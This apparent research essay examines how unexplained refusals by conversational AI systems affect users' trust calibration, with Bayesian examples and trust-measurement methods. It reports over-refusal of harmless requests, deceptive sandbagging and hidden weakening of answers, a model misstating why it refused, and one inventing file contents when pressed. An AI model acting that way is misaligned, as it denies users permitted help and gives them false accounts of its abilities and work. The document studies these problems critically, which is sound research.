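# How unexplained refusals by conversational AI affect users' trust calibration

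## Refusals, hidden interventions and what calibrated trust means

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini decline some requests. Developers build in many of these refusals to keep the systems from helping with weapons, fraud or invasions of privacy. Others occur because the software lacks a tool or information it needs. The reply often gives no reason. Researchers who study trust in machines use the term "trust calibration" for how closely people's confidence in a system matches how well it works. An unexplained refusal is hard for users to interpret when they are trying to judge how much to trust a system.

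The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025), includes a harmless request for a list of real estate agents who specialise in homes in Plano, Texas. OpenAI approves a sample reply that lists agents with their contact details, and rejects one that begins "Sorry, I can't help with that" and then mentions the privacy of private individuals. Without the mention of privacy, users would have to guess the reason for the refusal, and their guesses could conflict. One user might conclude that the chatbot could produce the list but a privacy rule forbids it, and point out that agents advertise their phone numbers. Another might conclude that it has no way of looking agents up, and open a search engine. A third might conclude that it can look them up but finds nothing dependable, and start to doubt whatever it had said earlier about house prices in Plano.

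### Three kinds of refusal behind one phrase

A refusal is a reply that declines all or part of a request. The first user in the example suspects a policy refusal, where a rule forbids the answer whether or not the system could give it. The second suspects an inability refusal, where the system lacks the tool, access or skill. The third suspects an epistemic refusal, where the system lacks the knowledge or evidence to answer reliably. An unexplained refusal gives no reason, or only a stock phrase that would fit any reason.

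OpenAI's Model Spec approves the reply "Sorry, I can't help with that" when a user wants to multiply a tiny sample of a dangerous pathogen, but counts it as an error when a user wants a short paragraph arguing that conversion therapy is harmful. The second case is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request that the system could have answered. The word "can't" is much of the problem, because it can mean either that the assistant lacks an ability or that a rule forbids the request. When a user wants to read an old news article, the approved reply is that the assistant can't bypass paywalls, which sounds like a missing tool. But the example appears under a heading about respect for creators' rights, so at least part of the reason is a rule.

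*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts more than 8,600 refusals from public datasets that developers use to train chatbots into 16 categories under two headings. "Should not" covers developers' prohibitions, the law, privacy and dangerous information. "Cannot" covers missing skills, missing channels (a text-only model has no way to draw), requests that make no sense, and missing information. The missing information may be about events after the model's training data end, or it may be code that a user forgot to paste when asking for a bug fix. The "cannot" heading combines inability refusals with epistemic ones, but the difference matters for trust. Learning that a chatbot lacks facts on a subject gives a user reason to doubt its answers, while learning that it cannot open a link does not.

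Von Recum and colleagues also stopped trying to make their categories mutually exclusive. For example, if a user asks a text-only model for an obscene picture, the model has two reasons to decline, either of which is sufficient. It cannot produce pictures, and the content is obscene. A user who hears only one of these reasons will expect the request to succeed once that obstacle is gone.

Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety are worded alike, and they are also partly alike inside the models. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) assembled 213 sets of matched requests for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. In a typical template, the user asks how to find the phone number of either someone who does not exist or a real and sensitive target. Each version was paired with a similar request that a model should answer. The researchers compared the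 internal activations of three open models, with seven to nine billion parameters, and of versions they had retrained to refuse on both grounds. Activations for the refused requests differed from those for the answerable ones in much the same direction for both kinds of refusal. The cosine similarity (1 means an identical direction) reached 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer of closest agreement. Signals specific to one kind emerged mainly in the upper layers. Son and colleagues describe a model that first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. If large commercial systems work the same way, some trace of the reason is present when they produce a stock refusal, but a trace that researchers can detect does not show that the model could report the reason accurately.

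Bare refusals may be getting rarer, at least for plainly harmful requests. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified the rationale in the 77% of replies that did not comply. Of these, 70% gave ethical reasons, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the system's own rules and 1% cited a lack of capability. Three models mostly refused without giving a reason, and all were older: GPT-4o (92% of its refusals) and two versions of Llama 3.1 (68% and 77%). Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason 92% of the time. Because every prompt was harmful, the figures do not measure over-refusal and provide little evidence about epistemic refusals. They also cover only the reasons models stated, which may differ from what caused the refusals.

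### Where an intervention can happen

The text of a refusal may come from the model or from a system around it, and the user usually can't tell which. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025), an audit of how chatbots handled questions about the 2024 European and American elections, adapts the distinction between passive and active moderation from research on social media. Passive moderation changes the model through further training, while active moderation adds a layer on top that denies the user a response.

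When a refusal comes from training, the user sees an ordinary reply in the model's usual voice, which may or may not give a reason. Training can also bias answers without causing a refusal. Stanusch and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini, which Google had tuned to depict diverse people and which then drew a black, female-looking figure when users asked for a pope. The picture was odd enough to reveal the tuning, but a similar bias in prose would be much harder to spot.

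Some refusals come from instructions that users may not be able to see. Many people use a model inside another company's product, and that company, the operator, writes standing instructions for it. Model developers' own rules rank above these. OpenAI, for example, gives every instruction a level of authority, with a small set of hard rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults that developers and users can change. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models gives the example of an airline whose customer-service assistant is told not to discuss current weather, probably so that it does not seem to be predicting delays. If the assistant says it can't discuss the weather, a customer who can't see the instruction could naturally suppose that it has no weather data. Anthropic wants Claude always to be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, even if it can't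 say why, so that they can look elsewhere. This policy is useful to users, but it also deliberately allows unexplained refusals.

A filter is a separate check on the user's message or the model's output. When it detects a risk, it stops the exchange and shows the user a fixed message. In July 2024, Microsoft's Copilot responded to an election question with "Looks like I can't respond to this topic" and referred the user to Bing search. Stanusch and colleagues report evidence in the code of Copilot's web page of an extra blocking layer added that May. The user would see the same message whether or not the model had a good answer. Developers who use models through a programming interface may see even less. In 2% of the cases that Li and colleagues collected, a safety filter blocked the request and returned only an error, which they describe as in some ways a maximally bare refusal.

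Routing passes the request to another model, perhaps a more cautious one, so the user still gets a normal reply, though its style or quality may have changed. The switch is a visible fallback if the system announces it and a hidden intervention if it doesn't. A hidden intervention is any change to the answer, or to the model that gives it, that the system doesn't tell the user about.

Finally, a system can weaken the answer itself, sometimes openly. OpenAI favours partial compliance in many risky cases, meaning a reply that gives safe general information and leaves out the dangerous detail. If a user asks for a methamphetamine recipe, the assistant may describe the drug's components and risks but not quantities, temperatures or durations. The user can see where the limit lies if the reply mentions the omission, but otherwise the reply looks like the system's best effort. Anthropic calls the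 worst form of this deceptive sandbagging, a deliberately poorer answer that passes for the best available, and tells Claude not to do it. Claude may keep its reasons private but should be open that it is not helping. This standard doesn't show that Claude meets it, and it doesn't cover what a filter or router does around the model. ChatGPT's safety router and the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 brought switching and weakening to wide public notice.

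### Trust, reliance and calibration

The concepts used to describe users' trust in chatbots come from older studies of autopilots, ships and factories. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of that work by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as whether someone accepts, checks or ignores a chatbot's answer. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. Lee and See note that an operator may trust a machine and still leave it off because there is too little time or because engaging it is more trouble than it is worth. Conversely, a student in a hurry may copy out a chatbot's answer that he only half believes.

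Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do, which for a chatbot means how reliable it is on the task at hand. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and undertrust is trust that falls short of them. Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", but a person can expect too little of a machine without being suspicious of it.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley had already named the behaviour that goes with each error: misuse is overreliance, and disuse is neglect or underuse. Misuse in this sense does not mean malicious use, as the word suggests in AI policy. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman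 and Riley found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the danger is. Over-refusal seems similar, because a filter tuned to catch rare malicious requests can easily stop many harmless ones. But unlike an alarm, which a pilot can often silence before carrying on, a refusal leaves the user without an answer.

Well-placed trust also has to be specific. Lee and See use "functional specificity" to mean the degree to which trust follows the particular functions of a system instead of the system as a whole. A user with high functional specificity would lower their expectations only about contact details after the Plano refusal. Temporal specificity is the same idea applied to changes over time. Routing makes it harder to achieve, because trust that fitted the first model may not fit its replacement, and a user who does not know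 about the switch has no reason to adjust.

People base their trust in a system on information about what it does, how it works and why its designers built it, which Lee and See call performance, process and purpose. Users learn mostly about a system's purpose when it refuses because of a policy, and about its performance when it refuses because it can't do the task. If the refusal is unexplained, they have to guess which of these it reflects.

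Satisfaction is a judgement of how an exchange went, whereas trust concerns an outcome that is still uncertain. Someone who asks about a drug dose and learns that the chatbot has no reliable information may leave annoyed but with better grounds for trusting its next answer. Users may be pleased with a fluent wrong answer until somebody finds the mistake, and people may never discover that an answer was secretly weakened. Ratings of how frustrating or useful a refusal seemed therefore do not measure trust, let alone whether it is deserved. Classifying the wording of refusals does not measure trust either, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether different styles of refusal affect it.

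### Where users get their picture of the system

Trust in a system depends on the user's beliefs about how it behaves, which make up a mental model. In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), Norman used the term for the internal models people form of the things they interact with, which help them predict and explain how those things behave. A user's mental model of a chatbot consists of working beliefs about what it can do, what it will do and what it gets wrong. Mental models are incomplete and unstable, and people confuse similar devices with one another. Norman watched experienced users of pocket calculators press the clear button several times before each problem, even on machines that didn't need it. Some admitted that habits like this were superstition, but Norman thought the extra pressing was a sensible simplification because one rule then worked for every calculator. Someone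 who moves between several chatbots, each with its own tools, rules and operator instructions, has at least as much to mix up.

Three years later, Norman's *Cognitive Engineering* explained that users build their model of a system from what he called the system image, rather than from the designer's conception of it. The system image is everything users come into contact with, and he included controls, displays, manuals and error messages. Refusals are also part of it. Few users will read a model specification or a constitution, so for many of them refusals are one of the few places where they can see a chatbot's limits. A hidden intervention reveals no limit, and it can even mislead users, since they will take the weaker answer as a fair sample of what the system can do.

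### Two questions to calibrate

A pilot mainly has to judge whether an autopilot will fly the plane properly. A chatbot's user has to be calibrated both on whether its answers are right and on what it is able and willing to do. A user can be well calibrated on one and not the other. For example, someone might judge quite accurately how often a chatbot's facts about Texas housing are correct, but wrongly believe that it cannot look up an agent in Plano, and so never ask again. Someone else might know exactly which topics it declines and accept everything else unchecked.

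Research on calibration has concentrated on whether answers are right, because the usual formulas compare trust with correctness and a refused request gives no answer to score. Judging what the system is able and willing to do is hard because "I can't help with that" doesn't distinguish inability from a policy refusal, after which the system may be able to help but unwilling. A user who takes a policy refusal for inability will underestimate what the system knows, while one who takes inability for unwillingness will reword a request for something the software has no tool to do.

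## What a user can infer from a refusal that gives no reason

A user who gets an unexplained refusal has to infer the cause. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs from evidence, shows how much they can infer. The user starts with a probability for each possible cause, multiplies it by how often that cause would produce the reply they received, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

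Suppose a user thinks, before seeing how the chatbot words its refusal, that there is a 0.5 chance that a rule forbids the answer, a 0.3 chance that the chatbot is unable to give it and a 0.2 chance that it does not know. (The numbers in this and later worked examples are illustrative.) The chatbot replies, "I can't help with that." If it uses this phrase equally often in all three situations, the user multiplies each probability by the same number. Rescaling the results to sum to 1 returns them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the user learns nothing about the cause from the phrase.

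Suppose a user assigns a probability of 0.5 to the explanation that the chatbot is forbidden to answer, and 0.3 and 0.2 to two other explanations. The chatbot then says it is "not permitted" to answer, a reason it gives in 90% of forbidden cases and 10% of the others. Multiplying each probability by the matching rate gives 0.45, 0.03 and 0.02, which add up to 0.5. The probability of "forbidden" therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.5, or 0.9.

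| Cause | Before the reply | After a stock phrase | How often this cause yields "not permitted" | After "not permitted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 0.5 | 0.5 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Unable | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10% | 0.06 |
| Does not know | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10% | 0.04 |

The improvement comes entirely from the gap between 90% and 10%, so it depends on chatbots giving the right reason, which they don't always do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that declined to collect data from a website because doing so "is unethical and against the policies of OpenAI". The service had no internet access, so it could not have collected the data under any policy. If mistakes like this made "not permitted" appear in 45% of the other cases, the same reply would raise the probability of "forbidden" only to 0.67.

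A stock phrase can also hint at the reason for a refusal. A chatbot might readily explain that it lacks a tool but not mention an operator's private instruction. If it gave only the stock phrase in 60% of refusals where the request was forbidden and in 30% of other refusals, seeing the phrase would raise the probability that the request was forbidden from 0.5 to 0.67. But users would need to know about this pattern to draw the inference, and the pattern may differ between chatbots.

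Sometimes the request itself rules out a cause. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues asked models to repeat Wikipedia passages pasted into the prompt. A model can copy text without knowing anything about its subject, so ignorance is not a plausible reason for refusing. Ruling out "does not know" in the example leaves "forbidden" with a probability of 0.625 and "unable" with 0.375, so the user is still far from certain why the model refused.

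Users can also ask again, but an answer on the second attempt doesn't prove that the chatbot could have answered the first time, because it may have made the answer up. In one conversation that O'Brien and colleagues examined, a user asked a model to show the contents of a log file. The model correctly said that it had no access to any such file, but after repeated requests it invented the contents. A user who believed them would conclude that the model had only been reluctant at first, so asking again would have replaced a correct belief with a false one.

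People also update their beliefs more slowly than Bayes' rule prescribes. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people worked with a simulated assistant whose accuracy the researchers controlled. Participants' estimates of its accuracy moved in the right direction but at roughly half the Bayesian rate. Someone who updated at that rate on reading "not permitted" would get to about 0.7 instead of 0.9. This is only a rough guide, because judging why a system refused differs from judging how often it is right.

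### How a rule can lead to undertrust

Mistaking a policy refusal for an inability refusal does little harm to the request at hand, because the user would not have got the answer anyway. It does more harm when the user generalizes from it to other tasks. For example, an operator might tell a company assistant not to give tax advice. When the assistant declines to say whether a home office is deductible, the user decides that it is bad with money matters. The next day the user adds up a page of expenses by hand, although the assistant would have done it easily.

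Whether this happens depends on how people generalise from what they see a system do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern the human generalisation function. They write b(x | f) for a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, and b(x | x′, f) for the same belief after the person has seen how the model answered another question, x′. The effect of that one observation is the difference:

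Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

To measure it, Vafa and colleagues asked survey participants how likely a language model was to get a question right, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. For most pairs of questions picked at random, participants didn't change their estimate. For example, a correct answer about a television sitcom has little effect on whether people expect a model to get arithmetic right.

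Failures had more influence than successes. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the survey data to predict when people would revise their beliefs, and ran it on 10,000 random pairs. The average predicted probability that a belief would change, by any amount, was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. The difficulty of the questions seemed to matter too. In one of their examples, a right answer to a basic question about colour does little to raise people's confidence that the model can answer a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer makes them more likely to change their minds about whether it can.

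If users count a refusal as a failure, these results suggest that undertrust spreads easily among questions that look related, but mostly not beyond them. That is a large assumption, because the survey included right and wrong answers but no refusals. Participants also judged unnamed, hypothetical models, one pair of questions at a time. Biswas and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by having people use a single assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and they found that beliefs carried over even between unrelated tasks. An estimate that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher on the next. By the same ratio, a refusal that lowered a user's confidence in an assistant's tax knowledge by 20 points would lower their confidence in its travel tips by 6 to 8 points.

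Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that failures on easy tasks weigh heavily because people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. Under that assumption, failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low general ability than failing a hard one. This reasoning works tolerably well for people taking an exam, but it did not hold for ChatGPT, which solved 82% of 414 school mathematics problems, against 67% for the average person. Its errors were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. Participants who predicted its results still relied on how hard the problems were for humans, and they lowered their expectations more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

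Dreyfuss and Raux then tested the idea on parents, using real exchanges with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They paired answers that other parents had rated equally useless, with one answer in each pair being a more understandable mistake. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for instance, advice on where to install the seat is a more reasonable error than advice on baby food. Trust fell 75% further among parents who saw the less reasonable errors, and 39% of them then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others.

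Over-refusals often involve requests that almost any person could fulfil, such as listing some estate agents or writing a short paragraph. A user who thinks of the chatbot as an exam candidate may wrongly conclude that it lacks even these basic abilities. A user who thinks of it as an employee may correctly infer that a rule is stopping it, because the task is so easy. When a hotel receptionist says "I can't give you that" about a guest's room number, people assume that a rule forbids it, not that the receptionist is unable to read the register.

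Some evidence also suggests that people value an AI tool about as much when it fails at easy tasks as when it fails at hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and made errors on 10%, 30% or 50% of its attempts, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use it. The average bid fell from $0.27 at the 10% error rate to $0.24 at 30% and $0.21 at 50%. Bids were not significantly different when the errors were on easy diagrams ($0.23) rather than hard ones ($0.25), though easy errors lowered people's stated expectations of AI more. Participants had seen a summary of the tool's error rate before bidding, and the errors followed a simple pattern. Someone who meets a handful of refusals over several months has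 neither advantage, so they may be more likely to judge the AI's abilities by what humans find difficult.

The conclusions a user should draw from a refusal depend on its cause. After a policy refusal, the user can expect more refusals under the same rule. After an inability refusal, they can expect trouble with other tasks that need the missing tool, while an epistemic refusal is a reason to doubt the model's answers to related questions. When the model gives no reason, the user has to guess which of these applies. Li and colleagues suggest that the reason a model gives may affect whether people distrust it, reword the request or change their goal.

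### How caution can lead to overtrust

Refusals can also make a system look better than it is. If a chatbot sometimes declines to answer, users might assume that it checks itself and is sure of the answers it does give. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that occasional refusals may signal prudence, but that frequent ones may make the system look incapable.

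In misinformation research, Pennycook and colleagues found that warning labels on some items led people to trust unlabeled items more, because they assumed those items had passed a fact check. This is called the implied truth effect, and it is recounted in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels for AI-generated images. Similarly, when a chatbot refuses some requests, users could place undeserved trust in the answers it does give.

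Whether refusals justify more trust in a system's other answers depends on which questions it refuses. Suppose a system would answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, but it refuses 20 of them. If it would have gotten 15 of those 20 wrong, it gets 65 of the remaining 80 right, or 81%. If its refusals are unrelated to correctness, it would have gotten the same 70% of the refused questions right, or 14 of 20, and it gets 56 of the remaining 80 right, which is also 70%. A user who assumes the system refused out of caution will expect 81% in both cases, which is 11 points too high in the second.

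More generally, if w of the 20 refused questions would have been answered wrongly, accuracy on the rest is (50 + w)/80. Refusing improves accuracy on the remaining questions only if w is above 6, the number expected if refusals were random. Policy refusals may well not reach that threshold, because developers base the rules on danger, privacy or law rather than on which questions the model tends to get wrong. A model could easily be more accurate than usual on a forbidden subject. If only 2 of the 20 would have been wrong, accuracy on the rest drops to 65%, and a user who assumes the model refused to avoid errors overestimates it by 16 points.

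Most chatbots refuse for a mixture of reasons. Suppose half the refusals come from rules and are unrelated to whether the chatbot would have answered correctly, and the other half come from missing skills or knowledge, where it would have answered wrongly three times in four. On average, it would then have answered 10.5 of the 20 refused questions wrongly, and its accuracy on the remaining questions is about 76%. The refusals therefore justify some extra trust in the remaining answers, but only about half as much as under the cautious reading.

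Users could plausibly, but wrongly, take a refusal as a sign that the system's other answers are more accurate, though this may be uncommon. Nahar and colleagues found that people did not rate a refusing system's answers as more accurate. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) found no sign that withholding some advice raised confidence in the rest.

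Anyone who did form the belief might keep it for a long time, because people often ask chatbots questions when they cannot check the answers themselves. A user who could check would see whether 70% or 81% of the answers they received were right, and could correct the belief without knowing how the chatbot would have answered the questions it refused. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people adjusted their reliance on an adviser only when the experimenters told them the correct answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had so far given only wrong answers persuaded people as well as one with a perfect record.

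### Hidden interventions as a problem of attribution

A user can at least see that a refusal has happened. If a system switches models or weakens an answer without notice, the user sees only the answer, and a poor one could also come from a badly worded question, a hard subject, bad luck or a weak model. Once users learn that systems sometimes do this, every poor answer has one more possible cause.

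A bad answer tells users less about a chatbot's ability if they believe the system secretly degrades some of its answers. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be strong or weak on some subject. A strong chatbot gives a bad answer 10% of the time and a weak one 40% of the time. If the user has never heard of hidden interventions, one bad answer raises the probability that the chatbot is weak from 50% to 80%. If the user believes that the system secretly degrades 30% of its answers, and that 60% of those turn out bad however able the model is, the same bad answer raises that probability only to 65%. This user would also think there was about a 50% chance that the system had degraded the answer. If the system really degrades 2% of answers, that chance is about 5%.

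So knowing about hidden interventions can push the two kinds of calibration in different directions. A suspicious user learns more slowly from the chatbot's real mistakes, because the user can blame each one on interference, and may go on believing that the chatbot is excellent when nobody interferes with it. The same user may also come to doubt the company's honesty and suspect that even good answers were better before an intervention.

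Social media users have faced this problem for longer. Shadowbanning means hiding a person's posts from everyone else without telling the person. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari, 2023) examines users' suspicions of shadowbanning on Reddit, where administrators use it extensively. Reddit has a little-known forum where a bot tells anyone who posts whether they are shadowbanned. Over a decade, 52,539 users posted there 94,173 times, and in 96.6% of cases the user was not shadowbanned.

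Suchow and colleagues acknowledge that posting in the forum is an imperfect measure of suspicion, since people may post there for other reasons and many who have suspicions will never find it. The figure also covers only false alarms, so it omits people who never suspected anything even though Reddit had hidden their posts. The equivalent chatbot users would be those who mistake weakened answers for the system's best.

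Suchow and colleagues also messaged 500 of the people who had posted and asked what had made them suspicious. The most common reason (16%) was that their posts had drawn less response than they expected. Others cited a removed post (10.6%) or something controversial they had written (5.5%). Some blamed a shadowban for technical glitches it could not have caused.

The researchers used these answers to build a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability that depends on its causes. It represents what users believe about Reddit, which may differ from how Reddit works. Arrows lead to a shadowban from the things users think provoke one, such as a controversial post or strict moderators, and from the shadowban to the things they think follow, such as silence from other readers. A user who sees the silence infers a ban, and does so more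 readily if they remember posting something provocative. The paper describes the network's structure without estimating its probabilities, so it explains how false suspicions arise but does not predict how many there will be.

One part of the network represents whether the platform uses shadowbanning. The company can change users' beliefs about this by disclosing or denying the practice, without changing the software. Similarly, announcing that some chatbot answers pass through a weaker model could lead many users to complain about quality even if quality had not changed. Telling users which answers are affected would prevent many of these complaints, because users would have a reason to stop suspecting the others.

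Without such notice, users can't easily settle their suspicions. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) describes shadowbanning as a folk theory that platforms deny and users cannot readily disprove, and says people usually try to prove it through comparisons. Chatbot users can compare today's answer with last week's, but the same model may answer the same question differently by chance. Asking the chatbot is no substitute for Reddit's bot, because models sometimes claim abilities they lack. Users therefore rarely have a conclusive way to test the theories about such changes that they share in interviews and forums.

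### What would refute these predictions

An experiment can test whether users draw the conclusions they should under Bayes' rule. Researchers could show people how often a chatbot uses each reply in forbidden, unable and ignorant cases, and then ask for the probability of each cause after a new refusal. If people consistently shifted their estimates towards "unable" after a stock phrase that is equally common in all three cases, they would be inferring something from the wording that the evidence does not support. If "not permitted" changed their estimates no more than the stock phrase did, stating a reason would not help calibration in the way the example suggests.

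An experimenter could test whether unexplained refusals lead to undertrust by giving everyone the same policy refusal, telling one group that a rule caused it, and leaving the other group to guess. Both groups would then estimate the chatbot's accuracy on related, harmless tasks and choose whether to use it for them. Equal estimates and equal use in the two groups would count against the prediction. The experimenter should ask about accuracy separately from the chatbot's willingness to answer, since a user who expects further refusals may still trust its answers. Varying the difficulty of the refused task would also show whether people tend to attribute the refusal to inability or to a rule.

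A test of overtrust has to keep the accuracy of the answers the same while varying the number of refusals. The prediction that refusals cause overtrust fails if people trust a refusing system's answers no more than identical answers from a system that never refuses. The average effect could also be zero because some people see refusals as caution and others see them as incompetence, so the study would need to ask participants how they interpreted the refusals. It could also compare refusals that track errors with random refusals, to show whether anyone notices the difference between 81% and 70% accuracy.

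The attribution account predicts that people warned that a system sometimes weakens its answers will blame more bad answers on interference, and lower their opinion of its ability less, than people who see the same answers without the warning. If the warning changed neither judgement, the account would be wrong for chatbots. Outsiders can sometimes detect a change across thousands of answers, but to check a suspicion about a single answer they would usually need the developer's own records.

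## How trust calibration is measured when a system sometimes refuses

Testing any of these predictions requires comparing a user's trust with what the system can do. Researchers have several instruments for this, but most suit systems that always answer. Wolczynski and colleagues note that in theories of advice-taking, the user always receives a recommendation and must decide how much weight to give it.

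### Trust questionnaires

The simplest method is to ask people how much they trust the system. The questionnaire AI researchers use most often is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension, so some researchers reverse the five distrust ratings and average all 12.

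Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether the ratings support that average. Each of their 1,485 participants watched a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated vehicle, and one of the two systems failed. The failing chatbot got basic facts wrong, such as the colour of the sky. The researchers then checked how well the ratings fitted a model with a single underlying attitude. Its RMSEA, a common index of misfit, was 0.157, well above the recommended limit of 0.06. A model with separate attitudes of trust and distrust fitted better. Its RMSEA of 0.103 was still too high, but it met the thresholds on two other indices. Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, which is strong but well short of −1.

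A single average can hide differences in how users react to a refusal. Suppose two users both start with an average of 5 on the trust statements and 2 on the distrust statements, for a combined score of 5.4. After an unexplained refusal, one finds the chatbot less dependable, and her trust average falls to 4. The other suspects it is hiding something, and his distrust average rises to 3.4. Both combined scores are now 4.8.

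Some individual statements have the same problem. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) uses a questionnaire that includes the statement "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs". Someone who thinks a company rule blocked an answer may suspect the system's intent but not its outputs. Scharowski and colleagues' videos contained no refusals, so it is unclear how well even the two-part version of the scale works after a refusal.

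Even a sound trust questionnaire doesn't measure calibration. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of competent AI use, describes a 12-item trust scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy. According to the review, however, a high or low score cannot by itself establish good judgement. A trust rating of 5 out of 7 may be too high for a chatbot that is right half the time and too low for one that is nearly always right, and the scale gives no way to convert that rating into a percentage of correct answers.

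Ratings also predict people's behavior only weakly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts for 18% of the variation. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because they found it socially easier to approach.

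### Perceived accuracy against true accuracy

If people instead state how likely an answer is to be right, researchers can compare the percentage directly with the truth. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did this with two measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) captures how far stated confidence is from accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

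The N ratings go into bins by confidence. For each bin Bₘ, conf is the average confidence and acc is the share of answers that were right. Suppose a user gives half of a chatbot's answers a 90% chance of being right, and 60% of those are right. She gives the other half a 60% chance, and 50% of those are right. Her error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.20. The formula ignores the direction of each difference, so a user who undertrusted the chatbot by the same amounts would also score 0.20. A study of refusals therefore also needs the signed difference.

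The other measure, the area under the curve (AUC), captures discrimination, meaning how well people tell right answers from wrong ones:

AUC = (1 / (N_right × N_wrong)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ I(Cᵢ > Cⱼ)

Here i indexes the right answers, j indexes the wrong ones, and C is the confidence a person gave each answer. I equals 1 when the right answer got the higher rating and 0 otherwise. The result is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Someone who gives a 75% chance to every answer from a chatbot that is right 75% of the time has no calibration error, but also shows no discrimination, because their ratings are the same for right and wrong answers.

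Steyvers and colleagues gave 301 people 40 questions each, along with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them for the probability that each answer was right. They also extracted the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its answers, but didn't show this to participants. Of the participants, 122 read the model's ordinary explanations. For the other 179, the researchers prompted the model to begin its explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". They then selected the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's, and the discrimination gap is the difference between their AUCs.

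| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE (lower is better) | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC (higher is better) | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

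With ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The GPT-4o results show why both measures are necessary. Its calibration gap was the smallest of the three (0.024), but its discrimination gap was the largest (0.188). People's overall confidence in it was about right, but they were poor at judging which of its answers to trust.

The levels of overconfidence are less informative than the discrimination scores, because the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they were drawn from, so a person whose expectations suited the full set would have looked overconfident on the selection. The benefit of matched wording may also be somewhat overstated, since the researchers chose the confidence cut-offs that gave the best scores on the same data. Averaged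 over all the cut-offs they tried, the calibration error for GPT-3.5 was 0.203 and the AUC was 0.649, both still better than with the ordinary explanations.

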